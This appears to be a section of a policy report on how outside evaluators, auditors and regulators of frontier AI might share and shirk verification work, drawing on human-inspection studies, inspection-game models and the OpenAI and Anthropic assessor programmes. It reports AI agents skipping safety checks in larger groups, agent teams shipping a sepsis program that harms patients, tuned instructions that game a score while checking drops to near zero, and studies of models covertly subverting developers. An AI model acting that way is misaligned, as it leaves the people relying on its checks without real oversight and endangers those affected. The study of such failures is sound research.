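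*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a later study by Cymek, did measure how many failures people found. Participants worked alone, in pairs that expected to be evaluated only as a pair, or in pairs whose members expected individual feedback afterwards. Pair members who expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and as pairs they found more failures than one person did.

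The lack of a team advantage in the group without feedback is a little surprising. If two people each find 25% fewer failures than a lone person, and each misses failures independently of the other, the pair should still find more in total unless the lone person finds at least 89% of failures. So either the lone monitors were very good, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect the gain.

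Frontier evaluators resemble these participants in some ways. They have other work competing for their time, and they may know that somebody else is checking the same claim. Signing their reports does not by itself make them comparable to the participants who expected individual feedback. Those participants expected somebody to assess how well they monitored, whereas readers of a clean safety report usually have no way to assess how well its author searched for problems.

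### One inspector after another

Outside evaluators usually start after the developer's own staff, and often have the staff's results. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether seeing the first inspector's results affects inspection effort. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. They searched images for rare targets, a task that imitated reading mammograms. Cymek measured effort by the time people spent and the area they inspected.

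In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see the first inspector's marks. Neither inspector showed any sign of loafing, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the marks and spent significantly less time searching than the first. Even so, second inspectors found about as many targets as first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

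Cymek planned the sample to detect large differences between groups, so moderate loafing in the first experiment could have gone unnoticed. But the result fits two earlier experiments on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, which Cymek reviews. In those experiments, people also loafed only if they came second and could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner. They did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks. The pairs still caught more defects than people working alone.

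The apparent quality of the first inspector's work also seems to matter. In a study of document checking, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when following a highly reliable colleague, but not when following a less reliable one. In another study, participants looked for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper part. Telling them that their colleague was very experienced did not change how many flaws they found, perhaps because they could see that this colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

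This is how, in Section 2, a developer that exaggerated its own testing weakened the outside check. An evaluator is worse placed than the participants who searched the copper part, because it may not find enough of the developer's mistakes to learn how far to trust the rest. It can run its own attacks before reading the developer's results, which puts it in the position of the inspector who sees no marks. This duplicates some work and probably produces some false alarms, which are a serious burden if each one starts an argument about delaying a release.

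Hospitals use the same arrangement for medicines, with one nurse working out a dose and a second repeating the calculation. The interview studies that Cymek cites describe three ways this can go wrong: people feel less responsible and make less effort, skip the second check when they are short of time, and defer to authority. Interviews can reveal how a double check fails, but not how often or how many wrong doses it prevents. All three problems are plausible for an evaluator that has four days to test a model and hopes the developer will invite it back.

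In some studies of real mammograms, two radiologists found slightly more cancers than one. In others, there was no difference, or the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. Cymek points out that none of these studies measured how hard each radiologist looked, so when a second radiologist didn't help, the reason could be loafing or cancers that are hard to see. Only about 3 to 5 in 1,000 screening cases involve cancer, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely find. An evaluator that has tested many models without finding a serious fault may have the same difficulty, whether or not anyone else is checking.

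### Two audit firms and one opinion

In a joint financial audit, two firms examine a company's accounts and sign a single opinion. Joint audits resemble frontier AI verification more closely than experiments with students in a simulated control room do, because the checkers are organisations, the company under review pays them, and either firm can leave work to the other. France requires joint audits for companies that publish consolidated accounts, while Denmark repealed its requirement.

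Comparing companies that have two auditors with companies that have one would not isolate the effect of sharing the audit. A company that chooses two auditors may be larger, more complicated or more worried about its reputation. Its accounts may contain more errors because they were harder to get right, or fewer because it had better accountants.

When the law requires every company of a certain kind to have two auditors, as in France, those companies can't choose to have only one. Researchers then have to compare French companies with foreign ones, which follow different laws, or compare different pairings of audit firms within France. A repeal like Denmark's lets researchers compare the same company before and after. But companies can still keep a second auditor, so those that drop one have chosen to do so, and other things may have changed in the same years.

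Fees complicate the comparison further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm charges 100 for an audit, two firms together charge 130, and both arrangements catch the same share of errors. The company pays 30 more for the same result, possibly for coordination and repeated work, and a comparison of errors caught would miss that cost. If the two firms instead split a fee of 100, they might catch fewer errors because each has a smaller budget, not because they rely on each other. For a fair test, researchers have to state whether they hold total spending constant or let it rise.

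Published accounts also don't show how many hours each firm worked or which errors both firms missed. Even a well-designed comparison of joint and single audits would therefore measure the quality of the accounts better than each auditor's effort. And financial auditors work to established standards on familiar kinds of accounts, whereas evaluators of frontier models are still working out which tests to run.

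### Groups of AI agents

Evaluators increasingly use AI agents to run tests and read transcripts. An evaluator that assigns ten agents to check one claim may have a free-riding problem among them, even if no other organisation is involved.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game in which each agent has its own case, with one option that is secretly unsafe. Only one other agent can find out which option it is. That agent must choose between earning a small reward on a question of its own and paying a fee to identify the unsafe option, which it can then post as a warning. Every agent earns a team reward if all of them choose correctly.

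The table gives the results for groups of two, five and ten agents, with 45 rounds of the game for each model and group size.

| Model | Agents that checked (groups of 2 / 5 / 10) | Rounds in which all agents chose correctly (2 / 5 / 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% / 97% / 96% | 100% / 87% / 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% / 38% / 15% | 78% / 2% / 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 48% / 27% / 18% | 18% / 0% / 0% |
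| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 37% / 41% / 44% | 16% / 0% / 0% |

Opus and Muse checked much less in larger groups, Sol hardly changed, and Nemotron showed no clear trend. The right-hand column measures how often every agent was right, not joint detection, so it falls as groups grow even if effort stays the same. Ten agents that are each right 96% of the time will all be right only 66% of the time, which is close to Sol's result.

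Ordinary free riding cannot explain why Opus checked less, either. Only one agent could look up each danger, so an agent that skipped its check could not count on anyone else to make it. The game is closer to the weakest-link case. Under Malenfant's standard payoffs, checking costs an agent 0.45 in fees and lost reward, and the team reward is worth 0.50 to it. For an agent that cares only about its own payoff, checking is worthwhile only if there is at least a 90% chance that all the others will check too. A single partner would therefore have to be at least 90% reliable, and nine partners would each have to be almost 99% reliable. Opus's behavior fits this calculation, though the results do not show that it reasoned this way.

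In a second experiment, Malenfant fixed the behaviour of the other agents and varied the fee and the agent's share of the team reward. Each model made 3,015 decisions. Sol and Nemotron never checked when checking would have left them worse off but the team better off. Opus checked in 46% of those cases, Muse in 70% and Fable 5 in 98%. The models answered nearly all test questions about the payoffs correctly, so poor arithmetic does not explain the differences.

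Fable checked only 20% of the time in the original two-agent game at the standard fee, so it is not diligent in every arrangement. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model will behave the same way when the arrangement changes. They should also be careful about instructions that reward agents for finishing their own tasks.

Good results can also hide a lack of checking. Malenfant used an automated method to optimise Muse's instructions for the game's score. The share of rounds in which all agents chose correctly rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that checked fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between advertised value and safety, and to zero when he reversed it. An evaluator that tunes its agents on known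 faults could likewise end up with agents that recognise those faults but miss new ones.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, come closer to measuring joint detection. They compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, on two software tasks. In one, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five models.

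Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On the other task, which was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.

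To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. A team got credit for a step if any of its nine members took it. Mythos Preview teams still tested less often than a single agent, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. The human pairs, by contrast, had found at least as much as a person working alone.

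These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap across the five models. This does not prove that they caused it, because the experiment assigned the arrangements, not the behaviours. On the recommender task, they account for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Nobody taking responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis results but a weak one for the recommender results.

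On the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, and to give all the agents a written safety specification. Without the specification, making one programmer responsible was less reliable, and how much it helped varied across models. It still helped more than telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, or having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither of those reliably closed the gap.

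The nine agents differed from the single agent in scope of responsibility as well as in number. The manager divided the program into eight parts, so each programmer had a narrow job, while the single agent was responsible for everything. On the software tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues always used eight programmers and divided the work among them, so they cannot separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of dividing the work. They also tested only Claude models, and several of the agents were building the system they should have been checking.

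The closest parallel in frontier AI is therefore a group of evaluators who divide the work, rather than three who all test the same biological weapons claim. One might test biological risks, another cyber risks, and a third might read the developer's policies, while nobody asks whether the model as a whole is safe to release.

### What a direct measurement would need

None of these studies observed professional evaluators testing a frontier model. A sponsor could run such a study by hiring the same evaluators to check several comparable claims. A public institute would also check a random half of the claims, and the evaluators would be the only outside party checking the rest. The sponsor would tell them truthfully which arrangement applied to each claim. The fee, access and all other conditions would have to stay the same.

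Days worked would be a poor measure of effort in such a trial, because the developer often decides how long the evaluator has. For example, SecureBio had four days with Astra, but that doesn't show how long it would have chosen to spend. Better measures would be the number of different attacks an evaluator tried, the hours its specialists worked and the leads it dropped. If the evaluator uses AI agents, their transcripts already contain much of this information.

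Measuring joint detection is harder, since the sponsor has to know which faults the system has. It would also need to record which evaluator found which fault before the evaluators shared their findings. Without that record, the sponsor couldn't tell whether two evaluators that each found half of the faults had found the same half or different ones.

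## How developers and regulators respond to outside auditors

So far, the system either had a fault or didn't, and only the verifiers made choices. But the developer also decides how much testing to do itself and whether to keep the promises in its safety framework, and it may decide differently once it knows others will check. Evaluators may also work differently if a regulator checks them.

### The inspection game

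Suppose a developer has promised to run a set of safeguard tests before every release. Skipping them gets the model out earlier, which is worth 1 unit to the developer, but it faces a penalty of 2 units if a verifier finds out. The verifier gives up 0.1 units to inspect the developer's test records, which always reveal a skipped test, and gains 1 unit for catching one. All the numbers here and in the worked examples below are invented.

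If the verifier always inspects, the developer keeps its promise and the inspections find nothing. If the verifier then gives up inspecting, the developer starts skipping tests. Economists call this the *inspection game*. In its only equilibrium, neither side can predict what the other will do:

- The developer gains 1 by skipping the tests and loses 2 if the verifier inspects, so it is indifferent when the inspection rate is 50%.
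- The verifier pays 0.1 to inspect and gains 1 if the developer skipped the tests, so it is indifferent when the violation rate is 10%.

In general, the inspection rate equals the developer's gain from a violation divided by the penalty, and the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a violation. The violation rate therefore does not depend on the penalty. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) treat this as the game's main puzzle in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*.

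If the penalty doubled to 4 and the verifier kept inspecting half of all releases, the developer would never skip a test, and the verifier would be paying for inspections that found no violations. The verifier therefore cuts its inspection rate to 25%, at which point skipping is tempting again. The developer still breaks its promise 10% of the time, so the share of releases with an undetected violation rises from 5% to 7.5%. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this a "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

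Violations do fall in this game when inspections are cheaper or the auditor gains more from catching a violation, and they rise when anything makes inspecting less attractive. Agarwal and colleagues include a loss that the auditor incurs whenever it audits a party that has done nothing wrong. A loss of 0.2 in the example would raise the violation rate from 10% to 25%. An evaluator incurs such a loss if its demand for records annoys a careful developer, who then doesn't invite it back.

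### Adding more verifiers

As in Section 2, each verifier may leave the inspecting to the others, but now the developer also responds. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) mentions a 2013 model with several uncoordinated inspectors, but in that model the chance of detection doesn't depend on the resources an inspector uses. In the calculation below, that chance depends on effort, and we assume that every verifier benefits from a detection, whoever makes it.

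The developer is indifferent between running the tests it promised and skipping them when the verifiers together have a 50% chance of catching skipped tests, however many verifiers there are. If the chance were higher, the developer would stop skipping tests and the verifiers would check less. If it were lower, the developer would always skip the tests, giving the verifiers good reason to check more. Adding verifiers therefore changes how often the developer skips tests but leaves the chance of detection at 50%.

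Take the fixed inspection cost first. Let m be the chance that a given verifier does not inspect. Joint detection is 50% if m^n = 0.5. An inspection only makes a difference if the developer has skipped the tests and all the other verifiers have stayed away, so a verifier is indifferent when

violation rate × m^(n−1) = 0.1.

With two verifiers, m is 0.71 and the violation rate is 0.1/0.71 = 14%. With five, m^4 is 0.57 and the rate is 17%.

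Now suppose that each verifier can choose any effort e at a cost of e²/2, and that a catch is worth 2 to each of them. The condition becomes

e = 2 × violation rate × (1 − e)^(n−1), with (1 − e)^n = 0.5.

A lone verifier needs an effort of 0.5 to reach 50% detection, and will make that effort only if the violation rate is 25%. Two verifiers need an effort of only 0.29 each, which requires a violation rate of 0.29/(2 × 0.71) = 21%.

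| Verifiers | Violation rate, fixed cost | Violation rate, rising cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 14% | 21% |
| 5 | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 19% | 6% |

The two columns can be compared in direction but not in level, because the costs and the value of a catch differ. In both, a larger group makes it more likely that somebody else will catch the violation. With five verifiers, this reduces the value of each one's search to 57% of what it would be if nobody else were looking, and that share can never fall below 50%. With a fixed cost, nothing offsets the reduction, because a verifier that inspects rarely still pays the full price each time. It therefore needs a higher violation rate to make inspecting worthwhile. With rising costs, each of the five verifiers needs an effort of only 0.13 instead of 0.5, and the last bit of effort costs about a quarter as much. This saving is greater than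 the loss in value, so the verifiers keep searching even if violations are rarer.

The improvement in the right-hand column requires a large enough penalty. If cutting corners remained worthwhile until joint detection reached 80%, the violation rate would be 40% with one verifier, 62% with two and 50% with five, and it would take eight verifiers to bring it below 40%. This is the turning point from Section 2, at an effort of one half.

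The rule that penalties don't affect violations holds exactly for a lone verifier with a fixed inspection cost, but it fails when either condition changes. With two such verifiers, doubling the penalty lowers the violation rate from 14% to 12%, because the verifiers inspect less and so duplicate less of each other's work. Undetected violations still increase, from 7.1% of releases to 8.7%. With a lone verifier whose costs rise as it inspects more, doubling the penalty halves the violation rate to 12.5%, and undetected violations fall from 12.5% to 9.4%. A regulator relying on heavy fines should therefore find out whether its evaluators can do a limited inspection at a low cost.

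### Whether larger penalties deter people

The theory has some support from outside the laboratory. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies did not find less crime where punishments were higher, and argues that the inspectors' reaction could explain this.

Laboratory experiments give more support to penalties. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, conclude from their experiments that punishment deters because people don't think through the other side's response as far as the theory assumes. Fines also worked in the experiment in *Encouraging compliance* (2014), where standard theory predicted that they would and that bonuses for complying would backfire. That prediction can follow if the inspecting authority keeps the fines and pays the bonuses, because larger fines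 then give it more reason to inspect and bonuses give it less.

Frontier developers employ lawyers and policy staff to anticipate regulators, so they may behave more as the theory predicts than participants in laboratory experiments do. They also release models only a few times a year, so each side has few chances to learn how often the other inspects or commits violations.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate 1,000 potential offenders and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers. Violations nearly always disappeared when penalties were either very high or barely larger than the gain from offending, while penalties in between worked least well. These results provide little evidence about AI. Players can only copy, so once nobody is offending, nobody can start again. High penalties also work partly because the model divides each player's probability of switching by the largest payoff at stake.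 A huge penalty therefore makes inspectors very slow to stop inspecting, and it isn't obvious why real inspectors would react that way.

### Committing to inspections in advance

In the inspection game, the verifier benefits only from catching violations. A regulator also cares about preventing them, and it can do so by committing to an inspection rate before the developer acts. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than half of all releases at the original penalty, the developer never gains by skipping the tests. The violation rate falls to zero, and inspections cost about 0.05 units per release. With this kind of commitment, doubling the penalty helps, because the regulator can get the same result by inspecting slightly more than a quarter of releases.

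*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this holds more widely. It models an authority that pays benefits to many applicants, some of whom may lie about their circumstances. If the authority commits to its audit rates in advance, larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help it, even if the applicants respond in the way that is worst for it.

A commitment to inspect is hard to keep because once the developer complies, every inspection finds nothing, and an agency with a small staff will be tempted to move its people elsewhere. A published schedule or a statutory minimum makes it harder to quietly inspect less. An evaluator that earns money or recognition only when it finds violations is poorly suited to this job, because keeping the commitment would mean a long run of clean reports that earn it neither.

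### When a regulator checks the evaluator

The same choice between committing in advance and deciding afterwards arises when the regulator checks the evaluator. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, analyse it for company accounts, but their model translates easily to a review before an AI release:

1. A system is either sound or seriously faulty, with equal probability, and its developer always presents it as sound.
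2. The evaluator never rejects a sound system. It detects a faulty one with probability β, at a cost of kβ²/2.
3. If the evaluator reports no fault, the regulator examines the system too. It detects a fault with probability a, at a cost of ca²/2.
4. If the regulator finds a fault that the evaluator missed, it stops the release and the evaluator loses L. If neither finds the fault, the release goes ahead and the public, whose interests the regulator represents, loses I.

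The evaluator's incentive is l = L/k, its possible loss L divided by its cost of effort k. The regulator's incentive is i = I/c. In this model half of all systems are faulty, so the evaluator's best effort is β = la/2, and an evaluator that expects no checks makes no effort.

Suppose the regulator decides how much to check only after seeing a clean report. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is faulty despite the clean report is (1 − β)/(2 − β), and the regulator's best level of checking is i times that probability. If a larger penalty makes the evaluator work harder, its clean reports become more trustworthy, so the regulator checks less.

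Now suppose the regulator announces its level of checking before the evaluator starts work. Every extra percentage point of checking will then induce l/2 points of extra effort from the evaluator. If l doubles, the same announcement produces twice as much extra effort, so it is worth announcing more checks. The best level solves

3la² − (8 + 4il)a + 2i(l + 2) = 0.

The table applies these formulas with i = 0.8 and doubles the evaluator's incentive. It assumes a regulator deciding afterwards has only the clean report as evidence.

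| When the regulator decides | Evaluator's incentive, l | Regulator's checking | Evaluator's effort | Faulty systems that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the report | 0.4 | 38% | 8% | 57% |
| After the report | 0.8 | 37% | 15% | 54% |
| In advance | 0.4 | 44% | 9% | 51% |
| In advance | 0.8 | 48% | 19% | 42% |

Doubling the evaluator's incentive reduces the share of faulty systems that pass both checks by 9 percentage points if the regulator commits to a fixed amount of checking, but by only 3 points if it doesn't. The evaluator works harder in both cases. Without the commitment, the regulator checks less, but the fall is small here, from 38.4% to 36.8%. Raising penalties for careless evaluators would therefore still help, but a legislature would gain much more if it also fixed the amount of checking.

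Committing has a drawback that the table leaves out. A regulator that decides afterwards can use what it knows about the particular case, which Gao and colleagues model as a private signal about whether the auditor missed something. If the signal were perfect, the regulator would examine only faulty systems, and at l = 0.4 just 17% of them would pass both checks. Gao and colleagues find that deciding afterwards is better for the regulator if and only if its signal is informative enough. Higher checking costs and stronger auditor incentives both favour committing.

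Until 2002, American financial auditing relied heavily on peer review, in which experienced auditors judged one another's work. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors follow procedures set in advance. In AI, a testing institute with its own biologists and security researchers might notice when a clean report looks suspicious, so it could reasonably keep some discretion over re-examining reports. A state agency that has just started to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) probably couldn't spot such a report, so it would do better to announce how many it will re-examine.

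The model treats the developer as passive, but a real AI developer may test less because two other parties will look. The model also assumes that an auditor loses nothing from missing a fault unless the regulator finds it, while a nonprofit evaluator may care about the harm itself or about its own reputation. Gao and colleagues describe the evidence on peer review and PCAOB inspection as mixed, and their prediction that the two systems respond to auditor incentives in opposite directions still needs testing.

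A regulator could judge an evaluator by the number of violations it reports instead of checking its work. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a model of delegated monitoring, shows why this can fail. Suppose developers have made 100 commitments. If an evaluator checks 20% of them and developers break 50, it catches 10. If it checks 50% and the greater risk of detection reduces violations to 20, it also catches 10. The regulator sees the same number and pays the same amount, so an evaluator that cares mainly about money does less checking. In the model, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the regulator can get from the evaluator. If the evaluator instead cares strongly about stopping violations, the regulator can get only high levels of monitoring.

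### Whether outside review displaces internal testing

Brundage and colleagues write that audits complement a company's internal safety work and do not replace it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) takes the same position, on the grounds that internal teams know their own systems best. Both describe how outside review ought to work, but a developer that expects an evaluator to find its mistakes has a reason to put less effort into finding them itself.

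How much less a developer tests with an outside evaluator depends on what it loses when the evaluator finds a fault. Suppose the developer loses 0.5 units if nobody finds a fault before release, 0.1 if an evaluator reports it privately, and nothing if its own staff find it first. The developer chooses t, the chance that its staff find the fault, and testing costs it t²/2. Without an evaluator, it chooses 0.5. If an evaluator will find half of the faults that staff miss, finding the fault internally saves the developer 0.5 half the time and 0.1 the other half, an average of 0.3, so it chooses 0.3. The chance that either the staff or the evaluator finds the fault rises from 50% to 65%, but it would have reached 75% if the developer had kept testing as much as before.

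If the evaluator publishes its findings and the developer loses 0.7 from a published fault through delay and embarrassment, the developer raises its own effort to 0.6 and joint detection reaches 80%. In this model, outside review increases internal testing only if the developer loses more from a fault the evaluator finds than from one nobody finds. The effect is largest for faults that would harm third parties and be hard to trace. If the developer loses only 0.1 from an undiscovered fault of this kind, it chooses an effort of 0.1 on its own and 0.4 when the evaluator publishes. However, a developer facing such a loss from publication will also look for an evaluator that discloses less.

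Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who anticipate independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. They also expect auditors who work with several companies to spread good practices among them, which could improve internal testing even without penalties. But they acknowledge that audits have costs, which rise with the level of assurance. A safety team with a fixed budget might have to run fewer of its own tests to free up money or staff time for an audit.

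Displacement is probably least likely when the evaluator reviews the developer's own work. The Forum notes that a review of the full safety argument needs test evidence, an account of the methods and the thresholds behind the decision, so a developer that ran no tests would have little to submit. An evaluator that brings its own tests can more easily make up for missing internal ones. Displacement is most likely when outsiders provide specialist expertise, which the Forum presents as an advantage because developers get it without "maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". That may be a sensible way to use scarce biologists, but it means that one group of specialists tests the claim when two might have.

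The scope of an audit matters for the same reason. If the audit covers whether staff ran the tests they promised, cutting those tests is a violation the auditor can find, whereas an auditor that only tests the model may not notice. California's SB 813 focuses on internal controls, so it should help protect internal testing.

Outside review can also change what developers test without changing how much they test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models a developer that wants a high score and knows more tasks than the evaluator does. The developer has no reason to work on other tasks if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests. Drawing the tests at random and keeping them private leads the developer to work on other tasks that it thinks might come up. This advantage shrinks over repeated rounds as the developer learns what the evaluator tends to test. The model is about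 capabilities, but a safety team could similarly concentrate on the attacks it expects from a familiar evaluator and neglect the rest.

The evidence for either effect is thin. The faults that AISI and CAISI found before release show that outside review added something to the developers' own testing, but not whether the developers tested more or less because they expected that review. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have credited external review with strengthening their internal evaluations, but these are the companies' own accounts. The paper's account of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, shows the danger of relying too much on a manufacturer's own certification. It is better evidence that official checks can give way to a manufacturer's own checks than that manufacturers check less when officials also do so. In the image-search experiment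 in Section 3, people who inspected first showed no sign of slacking when the second inspector could not see their marks, but unlike developers, they had no launch date to meet.

Illinois may soon provide better evidence. Large developers there must publish their safety frameworks a year before audits become compulsory, so researchers will be able to compare how much internal testing companies promise before and after the audits begin. Researchers would also need the test records to see whether companies actually run fewer tests.

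## Dividing the claims and deciding how many parties check each

An audit can protect a developer's internal testing if it covers whether staff ran the tests they promised, but only if someone has assigned that claim to an evaluator. Whoever sets up the checking (the sponsor) should therefore decide which claims need a verifier before deciding how many evaluators to invite.

### A procedure for dividing the claims

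1. *List the claims.* Start from the decision at stake, such as releasing a model, and write down what has to be true for it to be safe. Split each claim until it is clear what would prove it false. Include claims about the developer's practice, and one about the whole: that the separate claims, if true, are enough to justify the decision.
2. *Name one responsible verifier for each claim.* It should agree in writing to report on the claim and have the access to do so. Others can help, but if three evaluators are all "looking at" a claim, each can wait for the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma.
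3. *Mark the claims that need a second verifier.* These are mostly claims that would do great harm if false, that one verifier could easily get wrong, and for which a second verifier is available that would make different mistakes.
4. *Look for claims nobody holds.* Compare the list with past incidents, the developer's published commitments and whatever each evaluator's agreement leaves out.

Employees can help with the fourth step. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

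The developer should not write the list of claims alone. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. OpenAI knows its own systems better than anyone, so its list is a sensible first draft. But if OpenAI leaves out an awkward claim, no evaluator will be responsible for that claim unless somebody else adds it.

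### What OpenAI's four assessors cover

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside the company for a time. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the scope of each agreement at length.

Apollo's assignment is the easiest to turn into a list of claims. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims about *subversion*, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. METR will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for what it does. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.

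Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is useful, but it is closer to lending the developer expertise than to checking a claim on the public's behalf.

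The table applies the procedure to these agreements. The first four claims are Apollo's own, slightly reworded. Each of the others either restates one of the remaining scopes as a claim or is a claim a reader might expect to find.

| Claim | Responsible assessor | Other relevant checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Apollo | METR, for one training run |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Apollo | Transluce, on the quality of OpenAI's tests |
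| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Apollo | None in the programme |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Apollo | Possibly METR's monitoring assessment |
| OpenAI's tests and monitors missed no serious misbehaviour in its largest training run | METR | Apollo, in part |
| Internal monitoring catches misbehaving models | METR, if the two agree on a scope | An earlier test by METR and Redwood Research |
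| OpenAI's alignment tests are good and cover enough | Transluce | None in the programme |
| Test results properly inform release decisions | Nobody yet | Transluce may receive information in early 2027 |
| OpenAI keeps its safety commitments | Nobody | None in the programme |
| The separate findings justify a release | Nobody | None in the programme |

Mowshowitz complains that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and judging by the published scopes, he is right. OpenAI could skip a test it had promised to run while all four of Apollo's claims remained true, and Apollo would have no duty to report it. Transluce's follow-on assessment would come closest, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results inform release decisions. But OpenAI and Transluce only intend to do this work, which would take about eight weeks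 in early 2027, and learning how OpenAI makes decisions falls short of checking whether it kept a promise.

OpenAI also says that the programme supports its pledge under the White House accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. That is compatible with the complaint, because an assessor can show that a monitor works well without showing that OpenAI switches it on whenever it has promised to.

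Mowshowitz goes further and calls this check the primary function of an evaluator, which is debatable. If a sponsor could afford only one check, testing whether models subvert their developers might well matter more than testing whether staff followed the procedure. But if assessors don't check commitments, the developer can cut its own testing with little risk that they will notice. A public body is now raising similar questions in court, though a lawsuit can establish what happened only after the event. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

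Past incidents are another gap. METR had asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face breach as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. The breach involved many agents working together. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the breach, as saying that good methods for overseeing such groups are lacking. None of the scopes quoted in thezvi mentions groups of agents, although METR could look for such behaviour in the training run it examines.

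Apollo should also see Transluce's conclusions before it decides how far to rely on the test results it will receive from OpenAI, because Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's tests are any good. If both start at about the same time, Transluce will finish more than two months before Apollo, and Apollo could have the conclusions by then.

The table leaves out biological and cyber misuse, which other verifiers examine outside this programme. A complete list for a release would have to include them.

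### Anthropic's three levels of evaluator

OpenAI gave each assessor a topic, whereas Anthropic sorts evaluators into levels. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators at the first level conduct narrow investigations, those at the second receive more information, and those at the third have access much like an employee's. Their rights to publish also differ.

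SecureBio is at the first level. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. METR is at the third level, with six people inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this arrangement on 15 October, and METR was then the only evaluator at that level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's list of publications includes later reviews of two other parts of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and on automated research and development (5 November).

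Accenture's assignment is much broader. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, as set out in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This overlaps with METR's work on alignment and could overlap with SecureBio's on biological safeguards. Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, and its deal with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Overlap can be valuable only if it is clear who is responsible for each claim. An assignment to "test safeguards" leaves unclear whether SecureBio or Accenture should have found a particular way around the biological ones.

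Dividing the work by chapters of a risk report lets anyone see which chapters have a reviewer, but its weakness is that Anthropic chose the chapters. METR's wider role could make up for this, because it can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. METR is therefore an obvious candidate to check this at Anthropic, while no party is assigned to check it at OpenAI. Being able to check the commitments is still weaker than having to report on them, and Anthropic could close the gap by making METR responsible for an annual finding.

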